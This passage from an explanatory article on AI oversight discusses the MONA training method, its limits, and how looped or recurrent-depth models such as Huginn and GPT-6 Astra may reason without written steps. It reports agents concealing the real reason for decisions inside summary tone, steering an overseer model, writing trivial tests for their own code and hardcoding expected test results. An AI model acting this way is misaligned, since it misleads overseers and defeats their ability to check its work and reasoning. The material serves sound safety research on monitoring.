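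However, the penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent hid it in the tone anyway. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

The experiment also shows a limit of measures like CIR, because text can be causally important without being an honest explanation. The agent's decision depended entirely on the summary, since it saw nothing else, but the summary concealed the real reason.

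MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on results. In another version, a fixed copy of the model completed the task from each summary, and the reward for its decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed model, and nationality again influenced the decisions. Monte Carlo step labels, the cheapest kind to produce, work in much the same way, so they are a poor fit for this version of the safety case. Farquhar and colleagues list MATH-SHEPHERD's method among those that MONA rules out.

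The drawback is that a MONA agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. However, an agent that earns less reward can still do better work. In a programming experiment, the MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary one but wrote better programs, because the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests for its own code.

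MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected test results. Training can still reward the agent for persuading the overseer that an action is better than it is. The researchers think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and developed it for much more capable ones.

An approval reward could support self-checking better than a correctness label can. An overseer could approve of checking a doubtful calculation because the check is likely to be useful, even if it finds no error, and could do so before seeing the final answer.

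### Reasoning that stays inside the model

All these methods depend on reasoning that can be read. In September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", which might hide part of its reasoning. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputes that the technique made the model's reasoning less transparent.

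An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once before it writes the next one. A model with recurrent depth, also called looping, runs some of those layers several times. This lets it do more computation between tokens, none of which appears as text.

Raschka, a machine learning researcher, points out that looping doesn't by itself remove the written chain of thought. A looped model may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger ordinary model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In Kahn's report, several safety experts were less worried about Astra than that other companies might follow its precedent and take it further.

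The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* examines how much further looping could go and quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, who worried that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops at will. Huginn, a small research model, ran with up to 64 loops, but the essay reports that larger looped models have used only two to four. It is unknown whether hundreds of loops would be practical in a frontier model.

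Even a small increase in the number of layers could matter. The essay cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture, so the decline OpenAI measured in Astra can't simply be blamed on looping. The company's safety overview doesn't mention looping.

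A model can also change its answer without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied the 3.5-billion-parameter version of Huginn, which runs two layers, loops through the next four repeatedly, and then runs two final layers. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, the final layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction. Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 loops.

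In one example, the model was told that a starfish isn't a fish and had to choose what kind of animal it is. Its leading answer was at first "fish", then "echinoderm", which is correct. Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops in a row, another later did the same, and the model finished with the second. The model backtracked in 32% of cases. In 72% of these, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with about 33% expected if it had dropped one of the three wrong options at random.

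The evidence that backtracking helped is weaker. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking, and Cui and Ye conclude that the model does better because it revises. But 48% of the reversals ended on a wrong answer. If 52% of the backtracking cases were correct and "34% higher" is a relative difference, the other cases were correct about 39% of the time. The questions in the two groups may also differ. To show that revising caused the gain, the researchers would have to stop the model from revising and see whether accuracy fell on the same questions.

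Cui and Ye's study shows that something like backtracking can occur without any written steps for a PRM to score. They report that neither the model's design nor its training objective prescribed this behaviour. They studied one small model on short questions, so long reasoning in a frontier model could work quite differently.

Huginn's hidden states are unusually easy to read, but they show only which answer is ahead, not why. A supervisor who scored that answer after each of 30 loops would just be labeling an outcome 30 times. To supervise the reasons for the answer, people would need tools that can interpret the computation itself. Stuhlmüller and Byun had recommended limiting both the computation that people can't inspect and the intermediate results they can't interpret, and each additional loop adds computation that people can't inspect.
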